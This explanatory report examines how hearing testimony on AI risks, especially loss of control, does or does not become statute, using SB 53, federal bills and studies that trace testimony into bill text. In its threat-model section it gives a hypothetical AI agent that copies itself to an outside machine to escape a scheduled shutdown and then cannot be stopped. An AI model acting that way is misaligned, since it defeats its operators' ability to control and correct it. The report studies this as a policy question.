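# How legislative hearing testimony shapes which AI harms end up in statute

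## From a witness's statement to a section of law

Legislative committees hold hearings to collect information from officials, company executives, academics, campaigners, and sometimes people harmed by a product. Since the public release of ChatGPT in 2022, committees in the US Congress, US state legislatures, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada have held many hearings on artificial intelligence. Witnesses have warned about sexual deepfakes, voice-cloning fraud, automated denial of benefits, AI-assisted weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Statutes now address some of these dangers but not others.

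Translation means carrying a risk named in testimony into the text of a bill or law. Under-translation means that a risk appears in law less often, or with less force, than its prominence in testimony would suggest. To judge whether loss of human control over AI is under-translated more than other risks, we need to know how a statement becomes a section of law and at how many points it can drop out.

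### What happens at a hearing

*Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sorts congressional hearings into four kinds. A legislative hearing gathers information on the subject of one or more bills, and the committee is expected to amend a bill and vote on it later. It can also take place before any bill exists. An oversight hearing covers how executive agencies carry out existing laws and programmes. An investigative hearing looks into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties; it tends to be more adversarial, and its witnesses more often testify under subpoena and under oath. A confirmation hearing examines a presidential nominee. The kinds overlap, and committees draw on all of them when they shape legislation, so collecting only the legislative hearings on AI will miss some of the relevant testimony.

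Committee leaders filter testimony by choosing the witnesses. Witnesses then submit more in writing than they say aloud. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that Senate rules require most witnesses to file a written statement at least a day before the hearing, and that committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, the witness gives a short summary. Senators then ask questions, in some committees for five minutes each, and often send more afterwards for written answers. The printed record can include all of this, along with letters from people who never testified.

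A July 2024 Senate hearing on privacy and AI had four witnesses and lasted just under two hours, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). The appendix adds written answers to five senators and a statement from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with no witness on the panel. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the record of a May 2025 hearing, lists four witnesses and more than thirty letters, articles and statements from others. So "Congress heard about this risk" may mean that a witness described it to a full room, or that it appears in a document few members ever read.

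### Who writes the bill

Only members can introduce a bill in Congress, but they seldom write one alone. Their staff work out the policy, and lawyers in the chamber's drafting office usually help put it into statutory language. The House office had about 50 attorneys in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). Its charter requires them to stay impartial on policy and to keep members' communications confidential, as a lawyer does for a client. Members don't have to use the office, and it also advises on drafts prepared by others. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel offers senators the same kind of confidential help, from the first idea for a bill to its enactment.

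The role of outsiders is easier to see in California. Capitol Weekly, a publication on state politics, describes how the state's official drafters also work with people outside government if a legislator has authorised those people to speak with them. The state's bill analyses also name a bill's "source", the groups that brought or sponsored the proposal. For SB 53, the law on advanced AI that California enacted in September 2025, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

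This confidentiality makes it hard to trace a risk into law. The transcript and the bill are public, but the conversation in which a staff member told a drafter what to write is privileged. Contact before the hearing also leaves little trace. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in its guidance on arranging witnesses that committee staff sometimes meet witnesses beforehand to answer questions and go over procedure.

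### From draft to signature

Once a member of Congress introduces a bill, it normally goes to the committee that covers its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair decides which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on sending it forward. The chair also normally picks the text members will work from, though an amendment can replace it entirely. If a majority votes to report the bill, it joins a calendar of bills eligible for debate by the full chamber, but many bills on the calendar are never taken up.

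The two chambers then handle bills differently, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. The House passes most of the bills it takes up under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. In the Senate, supporters usually need 60 votes to end debate on a bill that a senator wants to block. Both chambers must agree to identical text before the bill goes to the President, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

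According to the Congressional Research Service, no rule requires a committee to base a bill on what witnesses told it or to follow a hearing with a markup. A bill can also advance without a hearing.

State legislatures follow a similar path, and a bill's text can change a lot along the way. Three California Senate committees approved SB 53 without a dissenting vote between March and May 2025, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. In September the Assembly amended it heavily before passing it 45 to 7, and the amended version became law.

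Other legislatures differ in how closely they link hearing witnesses to writing law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU legislation. Committees of the European Parliament can hear experts, but their main task is to amend the Commission's text, which Parliament then negotiates with the governments of the member states. British select committees take evidence and publish recommendations, to which the government replies, but they do not amend bills. A separate committee, formed for each bill, usually does that and may take its own evidence. A Canadian House of Commons committee commonly hears witnesses on a bill and then considers amendments to it clause by clause.

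### Misuse and loss of control

A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, by what steps, and to whom. Much of the testimony about advanced AI relies on one of two threat models.

Misuse is harm that a person causes with the help of an AI system. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, gave the House subcommittee an example in May 2025. A grandmother in Texas answered the phone and heard a voice indistinguishable from her grandson's, asking for bail money. The voice came from cloning software, which was working as the swindler using it intended. A suspicious bank teller stepped in.

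Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user in a way they cannot readily stop or correct. For example, a company with no harmful intent might set an AI agent to reorganise its servers overnight. The agent finds that a scheduled shutdown will interrupt the job, so it copies itself to a machine outside the company and carries on. In the morning the engineers see what has happened but cannot switch the agent off.

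A legislature can make misuse a crime because there is an offender to prosecute. With loss of control, the obvious party to regulate is the developer, whose duties have to apply before anything goes wrong, or at least before it goes very wrong.

Lawmakers define loss of control very differently. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, gives seven alternative tests for a "loss-of-control scenario". One is whether the system subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Another is whether it behaves contrary to instructions, which, read literally, would include a chatbot that replies in French to a user who asked for English. California's definition is narrower. The model must evade the control of its developer or user, and there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident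 of this kind will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

### A five-step scale

The scale below sorts mentions of a risk by their legal force, because a count of bills would treat a mention in a preamble the same as a fine of a million dollars a day. The quotation for step 0 comes from Kak's testimony, since no bill text mentions a risk at that step. The others come from SB 53, in the unofficial copy of the enacted law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation.

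| Step | Where the risk appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only in speech | Software in Arkansas that "cut the in-home care of 4,000 disabled people" |
| 1 | In findings or a preamble | "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" |
| 2 | In a definition | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| 3 | In an agency mandate to study something or receive reports | "The Office of Emergency Services shall review critical safety incident reports" |
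| 4 | In a binding duty with a penalty | "a frontier developer shall report any critical safety incident" |

A risk's step applies to only one text. Kak's example is at step 0 for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has no provision on decisions about benefits. Its closest language is a general phrase about the erosion of civil liberties. Another bill may well address the same harm.

Steps 3 and 4 are easy to miss in a word search. The sections of SB 53 that create the reporting system never use the phrase "loss of control". They refer to a "critical safety incident", which the law defines earlier to include loss of control of a frontier model (a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) that causes death or bodily injury. A definition therefore has little effect by itself, but it determines the scope of the operative text, the part that creates duties, powers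 or penalties. Findings have even less effect. They impose no duty, but SB 53 calls for a liberal reading of the act in line with its purposes, and a court might consult the findings to identify those purposes.

Even a step 4 provision can be modest. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest developer subject to it. A developer that loses control of a model owes no civil penalty under the act if it reports the incident on time and has followed its own published safety framework.

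A text can also skip steps on the scale. The U.S. Senate bill names loss of control in its definitions, but not in its opening statement of purpose, which lists risks to national security, public safety, civil liberties and labour markets. The bill would also have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for loss-of-control scenarios, and would fine developers that refuse to take part at least $1 million a day. As written, it puts loss of control at step 4, with a far heavier penalty than California's SB 53. But SB 53 is law, and this is the Senate bill's text as two senators introduced it. Anyone using the scale therefore has to record how close a bill came to becoming law as well as how strong its wording is.

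### Why a match does not prove influence

If a witness warns of a danger in March and a statute names the same danger in September, the testimony may not be the reason it is there. SB 53 looks at first like a case where testimony was the reason, because the legislature wrote in one of the law's findings that testimony from its hearings reflected advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk.

But the same finding credits another source, the final report, published in June 2025, of a group of experts. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened them after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. As the Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes it, the report warned of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which SB 53's findings list in the same order. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said that SB 53 drew on the report's recommendations, and the three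 sponsoring groups argued for the bill by going through the report point by point. Witnesses may have mattered too, but the report is the more likely source of that wording, and a witness who used the same phrase could have taken it from the report.

Some testimony comes too late to shape a bill's text. The amendments to SB 53 dated from September 5, 2025. An Assembly committee heard the amended bill on September 11, allowing two witnesses on each side two minutes apiece, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day. A comparison of the hearing testimony with the statute would show much shared language, because the witnesses were discussing a text that had already been written.

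In the case of the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill may have influenced the witnesses rather than the other way around. At the July 2024 hearing on privacy and AI, Senator Ted Cruz described a bill against sexual deepfakes that he and Senator Amy Klobuchar had already introduced, and he asked for its passage. Afterwards he asked witnesses in writing whether they supported it. Kak and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said they did. Congress passed the measure in April 2025 and the President signed it on May 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Software that compared the hearing record with the statute would find a strong match, with the testimony coming ten months before the law, even though the senators had written the policy before they asked the witnesses about it.

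The most useful evidence for separating these possibilities tends to come from cases where a witness asked for something the draft did not yet contain. Calo, for example, suggested several changes, including replacing the bill's 48-hour limit for removing an image with a requirement that platforms remove it within a reasonable time. The enacted law, which the FTC (the federal consumer-protection agency) enforces against platforms, still gives them 48 hours.

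## How researchers trace testimony into bill text

One person can compare Calo's request with the finished law and see that Congress turned it down. Political scientists have tried to make that comparison for thousands of statements at once, in work on financial regulation and nuclear waste, though none of it concerns AI. Still, anyone who claims that loss of control is raised in testimony but left out of the law needs a way to tell whether testimony reached a bill, and the available methods are weaker than they look.

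### Three theories of committees

*From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) compares three explanations for why legislators hold hearings, each of which implies something different about the text of bills.

Keith Krehbiel argues that most members of a legislature know little about most subjects, so they leave it to committees to learn what a bill would do. If Krehbiel is right, expert witnesses should have the most effect on technical provisions, such as a radiation limit or a deadline, and their numbers and phrases should turn up in the bill. Witnesses should have little effect on who gets money or authority, because members already know what they want on those questions.

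David Mayhew thought members of Congress mainly wanted to be re-elected. On this view, they use hearings to take positions in front of voters, and a witness is useful if they say something quotable in support. Testimony should then match the symbolic passages of a bill, such as findings and "sense of Congress" statements, which earn credit with voters without binding anyone.

Bosley and colleagues take a more hopeful theory, deliberation, from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Under this theory, people at a hearing can change one another's minds with better arguments. If they do, a bill should pick up the way witnesses framed a problem, or their general approach to solving it, more often than their exact words. It should also draw on several witnesses, whatever their rank.

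Under Mayhew's theory, a warning about loss of control of AI would get no further than the findings, step 1 of the scale above. Under Krehbiel's, it could reach the definitions and duties if the expert who gave it had something specific to offer a drafter.

Real hearings probably serve more than one of these purposes. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* (Park, 2017) cites Huitt's 1954 study of Senate hearings on price controls, where members used the hearings to reinforce views they already held. Park also reviews a 2009 study by Kasniunas, which found that interest groups' testimony was more likely to influence a bill at markup when the committee was moderate and bipartisan and its chair was inexperienced. In three case studies that Park reviews, Esterling, who later worked with Park on the 2026 study, found that lawmakers' use of expert information depended on how uncertain and ambiguous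 the knowledge was. If that holds for AI, expert testimony about loss of control is at a disadvantage, because experts still disagree about how likely it is and what would prevent it.

### Matching strings of words

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was Congress's main response to the 2007–2008 financial crisis. For *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a Duke University doctoral dissertation, Lerner (2017) collected the transcripts of about 60 hearings on the bill from November 2009 to July 2010. Lerner treated each uninterrupted speech as a separate document, which gave about 12,000 speeches by 418 speakers, and split five versions of the bill into sections. The version introduced in the House had 395 sections, and the final law had 268.

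Lerner then compared the speeches with the sections using WCopyfind, a program for detecting plagiarism in student work. It flags any place where two texts share at least five consecutive words, with some allowance for near matches. Lerner went through the results by hand and removed turns of phrase, agency names and other strings that carried no policy idea.

Lerner illustrates the method with a statement by Bill Foster on credit ratings. Foster suggested a three-digit rating, with each digit giving the probability of default under a different level of market stress. A section of the bill that called for a study of credit ratings gave the same scheme as an example. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the hearing took place in the previous Congress, which ended ten months before Lerner's sample of hearings begins, so what looks like the best match is not in the data Lerner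 analysed.

The sample also mixes witnesses with the people questioning them. By Lerner's count, members of the House and Senate gave 4,770 of the speeches, about 38 percent. When a senator's remark at a hearing reappears in a bill, the senator may simply have put the same idea in both places.

To find out which speeches had matches, Lerner ran regressions on 5,613 of them:

- Academics' speeches had about 1.7 times the odds of matching any part of the bill, and they matched about 2.3 times as many sections, with the other factors held constant. The effect was weaker for the total number of shared phrases, where one model found it only marginally significant and another found no significant effect.
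- Speakers who lived in the Washington area were no more likely, by any reliable margin, to have at least one match. But their speeches matched about twice as many sections.
- Campaign donations made no detectable difference, though Lerner calls them a weak proxy for trying to buy influence.
- Speeches on complex topics, such as risk management and enforcement, had more matches. Speeches on simple topics had fewer.

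Lerner's explanation is that members of Congress borrow from people they consider both knowledgeable and trustworthy. Academics have expertise and usually no money at stake, and people who live near the Capitol have more chances to meet members and staff informally. But the regressions can't rule out the possibility that professors and Washington policy specialists share more five-word strings with statutes simply because they talk more like statutes than other people do.

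If used to trace AI risks, the method would miss duties like the one in SB 53, which covers loss of control without using the phrase. It would also find a perfect match if a witness read a clause aloud to attack it. That mistake is more likely when witnesses already have a bill to quote, as they did for most of the period Lerner studied, because members introduced the House version of Dodd-Frank on December 2, 2009. Lerner wanted text that appeared in testimony first, but the software only finds shared words, so the researcher has to work out separately who used them first. Lerner also concedes that the method cannot find where an idea came from.

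### Scoring speeches with a language model

Bosley and colleagues try to catch borrowed ideas as well as borrowed words. They take a version of a bill from before a hearing and another from after it, and a simple program lists every difference. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, groups those differences into distinct policy changes and labels each change as technical, political, organisational or symbolic. The model then picks out the speeches relevant to each change, considers them together, and gives each speech three scores from 0 to 3:

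| Scale | What it measures | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal uniqueness | How early the speaker raised the idea | The speaker raised it first |
| Marginal contribution | How much the speech added to earlier ones | It added critical information |
| Correspondence strength | How closely the speech fits the change in the bill | It is a direct match |

Multiplying the three scores gives an influence weight between 0 and 27. For example, David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego, spoke at a September 2017 hearing on nuclear waste. For one change to a bill, the model scored a speech by Victor 2 for timing, 3 for contribution and 2 for correspondence, giving a weight of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. A 3 for correspondence would have raised the weight to 18, and a 0 on any scale would have made it 0.

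Multiplying the scores is questionable because it treats them as quantities. Bosley and colleagues describe the scales as ordinal, meaning that a 2 ranks above a 1 but is not necessarily twice as much. The instructions are a bigger concern because they have the model answer "What is the story of influence here?" before it scores anything. After writing such a story, the model is unlikely to give scores that indicate no influence.

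Bosley and colleagues tried the method on one bill, the Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017 (H.R. 3053), which was meant to revive the plan for a permanent waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and allow interim storage elsewhere. They counted 112 speeches at the hearing and nine changes to the bill, which makes 1,008 possible pairs of a speech and a change. The model classified 96 pairs as relevant, and 14 of those counted as high-impact.

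That last figure relies on an inconsistent definition. Bosley and colleagues define a high-impact pair as one with a weight of at least 6, and describe this as scoring 2 or more on all three scales, but three scores of 2 multiply to 8. Four of the 14 pairs weigh less than 8, so only ten meet the stricter definition.

The model classified 82 of the relevant pairs as showing at least some correspondence between the speech and the change. It attributed 45 of these to the way a speaker had framed the problem and only one to direct borrowing of language. If those proportions were right, a search for shared strings, like Lerner's, would miss nearly all the influence of testimony.

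Bosley and colleagues conclude that the case supports the information theory on where testimony has influence and the deliberation theory on how it has influence, and that it gives no support to position-taking. They acknowledge that their test of the information theory is incomplete. The theory predicts that testimony will affect technical changes more than political ones, but the model classed none of the nine changes as political, so there was nothing to compare. They call the study a proof of concept and say they still have to check the model's scores against human experts' judgement.

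### What the official record shows

The method works only if the hearing falls between the two versions of the bill. Bosley and colleagues date the bill's introduction to June 2017, the hearing to September 26, and the reported version to November 30. The official report on the bill, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017* (2017), has a different chronology.

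| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 26 | An Energy and Commerce subcommittee holds a hearing on the draft bill |
| June 15 | The subcommittee approves the draft |
| June 26 | H.R. 3053 is introduced, with a very similar text |
| June 28 | The full committee amends the bill and votes 49 to 4 to send it forward |
| September 26 | A subcommittee of a different committee, Oversight and Government Reform, holds the hearing in the study |
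| October 19 | Energy and Commerce files its report with the amended text |

The committee finished amending the bill three months before the hearing. The printed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To amend the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* (2017), is dated October because committees often take weeks or months to file a report after voting. Anyone who goes by the printed date will think the text changed in the autumn.

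The two speeches with the maximum weight of 27 came too late to have produced the clauses attributed to them. The model credited Katie Tubb of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, with a clause that allows interim storage once a decision on the permanent repository is "imminent". It credited Anthony O'Donnell, a utility regulator, with a clause that preserves the federal government's duty to dispose of the waste. Tubb and O'Donnell spoke in September, but both clauses are in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 3053* (2017), which is time-stamped June 27.

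The transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Examining America's Nuclear Waste Management and Storage* (2018) gives further reason to doubt the model's account. Tubb never mentions an imminent decision, and Tubb's main proposal, to make nuclear companies responsible for their own waste, was not in the bill. In the model's account, Victor warns that interim storage could become permanent and cites foreign examples, but in the transcript Victor cites no foreign examples and argues strongly for interim storage. Some of these points may have come from the witnesses' written statements, which the transcript omits, but the dates would still rule out influence on the committee's text.

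Bosley and colleagues also misidentify several speakers. They list O'Donnell, a Maryland commissioner, as a Nevada official, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists as a congressman from Michigan. They count 14 witnesses, but the hearing had five, and the other nine speakers were members of Congress. They also report that federal agencies had influence mainly through technical details, although no agency official testified.

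Their description of the bill is unreliable too. They quote a ten-year limit that does not appear in the reported bill's title on interim storage. They say the energy secretary must notify Congress of an "imminent" finding within 30 days and then report annually, but the bill requires notice within seven days and monthly reports. They say the committee avoided giving states a veto over sites, but the bill bars the department from using a privately run interim site without the governor's approval. They also say the committee deleted two "sense of Congress" statements, one about the Great Lakes and one about waste transport. The reported bill contains both, and the committee says it added the one about storage near the Great Lakes at markup. This last mistake affects the conclusion about position-taking, because the supposed deletion was the only symbolic change in the study.

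Some of these errors may come from the language model and others from comparing the wrong texts. A stronger model would probably make fewer of the first kind, but it would still produce confident scores for a hearing held after the committee had finished its work, unless someone checked the dates.

The new wording more likely came from bargaining among the members. Schneidmiller (2017) reported in *House Panel Advances Pro-Yucca Nuclear Waste Bill* that Democrats offered three amendments at the subcommittee's June markup and withdrew all of them so that the two sides could keep negotiating over the language. The rewritten section on interim storage appeared 12 days later. That sequence fits a negotiated compromise but doesn't prove there was one.

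### Reverse causation and common sources

Reverse causation means that the bill shaped the testimony, as it did when Lyman spoke at the September hearing. Lyman told members that the Union of Concerned Scientists had criticised a draft earlier in the year, and that the version since reported was "a little improved" in some ways and worse in others. Lyman then explained that the new text would let the Department of Energy pay for an interim site to be built but not move fuel there until regulators had ruled on Yucca Mountain. That speech would closely match the bill in a text comparison because Lyman was describing the bill. The senators who asked witnesses to endorse the TAKE IT DOWN Act created the same kind of match.

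Checking dates catches many of these cases. It helps less when the witness and the drafter both draw on a common source, such as the expert report behind SB 53. The testimony can then precede the law and match it closely, even though the law might have read the same without it.

The committee chair can also be a common source of both the testimony and the bill text. Lerner argues that chairs choose witnesses partly to reinforce ideas already in a draft. If a chair wants a licensing scheme for AI, invites three people who favour licensing and then writes a licensing bill, the testimony will predict the bill very well without having caused it.

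Research on environmental hearings shows how hard it is to tell whether a chair chose witnesses for their expertise or because they shared the chair's preferences. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* reports that, from 1988 to 2014, House committees invited about one more environmental group on average to hearings on a specific bill than to exploratory or investigative hearings. The researchers take this as a sign that legislators turn to experts when they have a law to write. At one hearing on bills to protect tigers, apes and other species, four of the six witnesses came from environmental organisations. Those four knew the subject, but a supporter of the bills would also have wanted to hear from them.

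Bosley and colleagues propose comparing the House and Senate to avoid some of these problems. The two chambers sometimes consider similar bills at about the same time and hear from different witnesses. If one chamber's text changes in the direction its own witnesses asked for and the other's does not, a common source is a less likely explanation. Researchers would still have to account for the different politics of the two chambers and for witnesses chosen because they agreed with the chair.

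Committee reports, such as the one on H.R. 3053, offer a more traditional kind of evidence. Federal law provides grants to help states prepare for nuclear waste shipments. In October 2015, Kelly Horn, speaking for a group of Midwestern states, told a House subcommittee that the Department of Energy was reading that law too narrowly. The department thought it could pay for training but not for safety operations once shipments began. The 2017 bill widened the grants to cover other safety activities, and the Energy and Commerce Committee's report cites Horn's testimony in explaining why. Committees write these reports to justify their bills, so they may give witnesses too much credit, but this one connects a specific complaint to a change that addresses it.

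Bosley and colleagues' method only covers hearings held between two versions of a bill, so it would have missed Horn, who testified more than a year and a half before H.R. 3053 was introduced. It is likely to miss some testimony about AI for the same reason, because a warning given in one Congress may not reach a bill until the next.

Text-matching and scoring also share a limitation that matters more for under-translation, which is that they cover only testimony that corresponds to something in a bill. Tubb's proposal to make companies responsible for their waste has no score on the correspondence scale, because no change to the bill reflected it. Warnings about loss of control would likewise go unscored if no drafter acted on them, even if a hundred witnesses gave them. To find out whether a risk was lost, a researcher has to list every risk that witnesses named and check whether each one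 reached the bill. Even then, a low success rate for loss of control would mean little without the rates for fraud, discrimination and the other harms raised at the same hearings, since most of what witnesses ask for never becomes law.

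## Which AI risks appear in US bills and laws

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 684 US federal documents on AI mention each of 24 risks, and how many cover it in detail. AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, appears in 38 documents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 112. The study didn't count how often witnesses named each risk, so the gap between 38 and 112 could have several explanations.

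### What counts as a document

The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA aims to include every federal law and regulation, enacted or proposed since 2020, that directly and substantively addresses AI. It also includes executive orders and the more interesting agency documents. State coverage is less complete because staff collect those texts ad hoc. Hung and colleagues kept only federal documents whose latest major step, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

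A document in AGORA may be only part of a bill, because the archive's staff split large mixed laws, such as the annual defence authorisation act, into separate documents for the parts that concern AI. Hung and colleagues mention one document that is a single section of a flood-monitoring act. The section sets up a hydrology fellowship at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible research priority. It counts as much as a major executive order. Every risk has a low percentage partly because the archive includes documents like this one, which would not be expected to address risks such as rogue AI.

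Bills that were never enacted also count as much as laws. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a notice about related research, cites the centre's separate analysis of 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of the 684 documents are therefore probably not enacted statutes.

The January cutoff leaves out nearly all federal activity in 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which supplied the risk scores, has since mapped more than 1,000 AGORA documents as they stood on March 23, 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) also has a version from June, but neither source updates these counts. The newer MIT map ranks much the same risks highest and lowest, but it combines federal texts with state and foreign ones.

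### How a language model scored the documents

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, scored each document from 1 to 3 for each risk. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A 3 means it describes measures against the risk with clear procedures, which typically takes at least a paragraph. Hung and colleagues call a 3 "good coverage".

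Scoring 684 documents on 24 risks produced 16,416 scores. According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before choosing Claude. The MIT team says a systematic validation study is still under way.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has already found some errors, and it warns that the model tends to report coverage of a risk that isn't there when a document uses governance language. An earlier version of the map, the initiative's *AI Governance Map*, said the model applied the category "governance failure" too poorly for the category's ranking to be reliable. That category is for documents that describe how oversight of AI might fail, and under the scoring rules, describing ordinary oversight isn't enough. Yet in the federal study, governance failure still has more documents with detailed coverage than any other risk, so its count of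 107 is doubtful.

The same bias could make the count for AI pursuing its own goals too high. A bill that requires human oversight of an AI system might get a 2 even if its sponsor was thinking only of ordinary mistakes.

A score of 3 is also a weak indicator of legal force. An order to study a risk and a duty with a penalty are at different steps of the five-step scale, but either could score a 3 here if the text is detailed enough. AGORA's own annotators consider only operative text when they tag documents by theme, but Hung and colleagues' published rubric has no such rule.

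### Breadth and depth

Hung and colleagues calculate two percentages from the scores. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those mentions that reach a score of 3. For AI pursuing its own goals, 38 of the 684 documents mention the risk, a breadth of 5.6 percent, and 10 of those 38 reach a score of 3, a depth of 26 percent.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | In detail | Depth |
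|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5% |
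| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human work | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |

Toxic content (which includes child sexual abuse material), AI pursuing its own goals (loss of control), and environmental harm have 38 mentions each, but drafters don't cover them in equal detail. Toxic content gets detailed treatment in 17 documents, loss of control in 10, and environmental harm in 2.

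Federal drafters who mention AI pursuing its own goals are about as likely to propose something specific as those who mention privacy violations. Both topics have a depth of about 26 percent, but privacy comes up in almost five times as many documents. The depth figure for AI pursuing its own goals is fragile because it rests on so few documents. If Claude scored three of the ten detailed documents too high, the figure would fall to 18 percent.

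Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit an established regulatory category, and less when the harm is complex or indirect, or when it's unclear who should be responsible. That could explain why loss of control comes up so rarely. It explains depth less well, because privacy and system security, their own examples of risks that fit an established category, both have below-median depth.

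The kind of document also affects which risks appear. National security and public administration are each mentioned in more than half of the 684 documents. An agency that buys AI software will want to know whether someone can hack it and whether it works, which may be why 332 documents mention security vulnerabilities and 261 mention a lack of capability or robustness.

### Where loss of control fits in the categories

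None of the 24 categories matches loss of control exactly. The category "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers systems that act against ethical standards or the wishes of their designers or users, even if people can still switch those systems off.

The dangerous capabilities category covers abilities that could contribute to mass harm, including deception, weapons development and self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself. The harm can come from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction, so these 123 documents could include bills about self-copying AI as well as bills about terrorists who want help with a pathogen. A third category, loss of human agency and autonomy, has 64 documents, 16 of them detailed, and includes cases where people hand over important decisions to AI.

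Adding up the categories wouldn't help, because one document can count in all three and many mentions are unrelated to loss of control. The figure of 38 is best read as a rough indicator that could be too high or too low.

The study's appendix also appears to swap the descriptions of two categories. It describes 4.2, fraud and scams, as covering cyberweapons and mass-casualty weapons, and 4.3, cyberattacks and weapons, as covering fraud. The main text uses the labels correctly, so this is probably a copying error. If the counts belonged to the descriptions rather than the labels, weapons would have 160 mentions and 62 detailed documents, and its lead over AI pursuing its own goals would be larger.

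### What 272 experts think of the same risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about the same 24 risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's estimates and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

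Assuming no additional safeguards, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 percent for power centralisation, and about 17 percent for AI pursuing its own goals. When they assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their average estimates fell to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities, 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 9 percent for AI pursuing its own goals.

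Power centralisation is a stronger candidate for the most neglected risk than loss of control. The experts considered it one of the five most severe risks, but only one federal document addresses it in detail. Even with precautions, environmental harm stayed at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment at 11 percent. Only two federal documents address environmental harm in detail, and only seven address inequality and job quality.

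The percentages shouldn't be taken literally. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. They also rated only the risks they specialised in, so the estimate for misalignment comes from people who chose to work on it. Even they disagreed, and some argued that AI systems don't have goals of their own. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which forecasters with good track records gave much lower probabilities of extreme outcomes than specialists did.

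Even a perfectly calibrated expert ranking of risks wouldn't measure under-translation, because it could show which risks deserve Congress's attention but not which ones witnesses raised. For example, the experts could all be right about power centralisation even if hardly any witness mentioned it.

### What state committees leave out

Reports by state AI committees are closer to testimony because many of these committees heard from outside speakers before writing them. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up such a committee and 18 had published a report. They recorded every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 research documents in the AI Risk Repository, which uses the same 24 categories.

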